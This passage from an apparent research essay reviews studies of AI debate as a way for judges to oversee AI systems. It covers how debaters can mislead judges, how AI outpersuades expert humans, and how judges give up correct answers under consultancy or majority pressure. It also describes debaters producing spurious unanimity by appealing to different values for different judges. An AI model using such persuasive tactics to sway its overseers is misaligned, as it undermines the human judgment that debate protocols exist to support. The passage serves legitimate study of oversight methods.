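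Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one case, a program was supposed to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a given number. The critic pointed out that the total for a three-node tree must be at least 5, but the program accepted a total of 3. The judge worked through this small case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic. In another case, debate failed. A critic correctly noted that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain.

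Elasky and colleagues used only one judge model in each pair, so they measured the accuracy of verdicts, not agreement between judges. They report that in the three pairs where debate helped, the same judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the critic's first message.

Their explanation suggests that debate would make judges agree for good reasons when the judges can check the answer themselves. Two judges who trace the tree program will both conclude that it fails, whatever they thought before. Nobody can check next year's traffic this way. The debaters can break the question into smaller claims, such as how many drivers a survey counted, but each judge still has to decide how much those claims should change their probability for E. Elasky and colleagues chose programs and puzzles because they could verify the answers, and they don't know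 whether the results carry over to less clear-cut questions.

### Debates about values

The conflict would also disappear if a debate gave all the judges the same utilities. That is a doubtful goal, since a values panel is meant to record what different people care about. There is little evidence on how AI debates affect people's values, but one study examines how the debates express values.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, had four general AI models and one system built for debating argue 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. An automatic method then labelled the values each argument appealed to, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. The AI debates drew on 5.4 to 5.6 of the ten values on average, compared with 4.9 in the human debates on the same topics. Individual AI turns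 also spread their appeals across more values than human turns did.

Li and colleagues then asked 120 judges from university debate teams to rate the debates on a seven-point scale without knowing who had written them. The judges gave GPT-5.4's debates 6.0 for how clearly they expressed values, and the human debates 5.8. But they rated the human debates higher for keeping to a focused set of values, at 5.9 against 5.5 for GPT-5.4, the best of the AI systems. In direct comparisons, they preferred the human debate's focus 74% of the time.

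A values panel could therefore probably tell which values an AI debater was appealing to, but might find it harder to tell which one the case depended on. A debater that appeals to many values at once could also give each judge a different reason to like the same option. For example, a debater arguing for the road might promise trade in one sentence and quiet streets in the next. Opposed judges could then both want the road, and the debate would have created spurious unanimity. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't measure the judges' own values, whether the judges agreed with one another, or whether they changed their minds.

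On factual topics, the human debates drew on about 4.5 values and the AI debates on 5.1 to 5.9, so a facts panel, which is supposed to decide only what would happen, would also hear a lot about what ought to happen. On topics about values, the difference was smaller and depended on the model.

The judges rated the human debates as much more human-like (6.4, against at most 5.4 for any AI system), so they may have guessed which were which, which may have influenced their other ratings. The topics came from only one language and one style of competition. The labelling method also makes mistakes, particularly with values that an argument only implies.

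### Evidence or persuasion?

A persuasive debater might also bring judges into agreement, whether or not the evidence supports the view they come to share. Separate pooling can't distinguish these cases. Suppose again that the group chooses the road only if it puts the probability of E above 75%. Both judges start at 0.6, which is the right probability, and the group chooses the repair. A skilful debater then persuades both to move to 0.8, and the group chooses the road. The judges agree about E before and after the debate, so the gap is zero both times and a check for overrides finds nothing wrong.

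AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policies and prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

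Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to how much information an AI system can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Information can be a good reason to change one's mind, so a persuasive system isn't necessarily misleading. But a judge can't check 294 words of claims in every reply. The AI's advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and judges in AI debates usually know less than the debaters.

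These conversations had only one persuader, and a debate has two. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with the right answer and met a consultant arguing against it abandoned that answer 51% of the time. In the debates, 12% to 20% of judges who started out right ended with the wrong answer, depending on their initial confidence. AI raters found that debaters used conflicting evidence as a tactic in 67% of cases, more often than consultants did, and that both rarely relied on emotional appeals.

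Human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment showed a similar contrast. After debates, 19 people switched to the true statement and 4 to the false one. After consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, yet average confidence rose more than after debates. An opponent therefore seems to make people's changes of mind more accurate, at least when both debaters are copies of the same model, as they were here. A debate between a stronger and a weaker persuader might give results closer to those of consultancy.

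Greater agreement among AI judges does not always mean greater accuracy. Consultancy narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from 81 points to 54, but mostly because grounded judges gave up correct answers. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, while that of the erroneous judges rose from 11% to 21%. Debate kept the grounded judges right but widened the gap, so an organiser who looked only at agreement would have picked consultancy.

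AI judges also gave way to majorities. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after a debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges who had the right answer gave it up more often than those who had the wrong answer corrected it. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, and discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference.

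Organisers who hope that debate will remove the conflict have reason to record each judge's probabilities before and after the debate. If the pooled numbers override a shared preference before the debate but not afterwards, the organisers can see whose probabilities changed, and ask which argument was responsible and whether the judge checked it. A word limit, such as the 100 words a turn that Carro and colleagues allowed, should reduce the advantage of saying more. It wouldn't remove persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as coached experts.

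Organisers can also include questions whose answers they already know, as Elasky and colleagues recommend doing before anyone relies on debate in a new area. If judges converge on the right answers to these questions, their convergence on other questions deserves more trust. But the known answers will mostly concern things like programs and published findings. Testing the judges' forecasts of what drivers will do would require building some of the roads.
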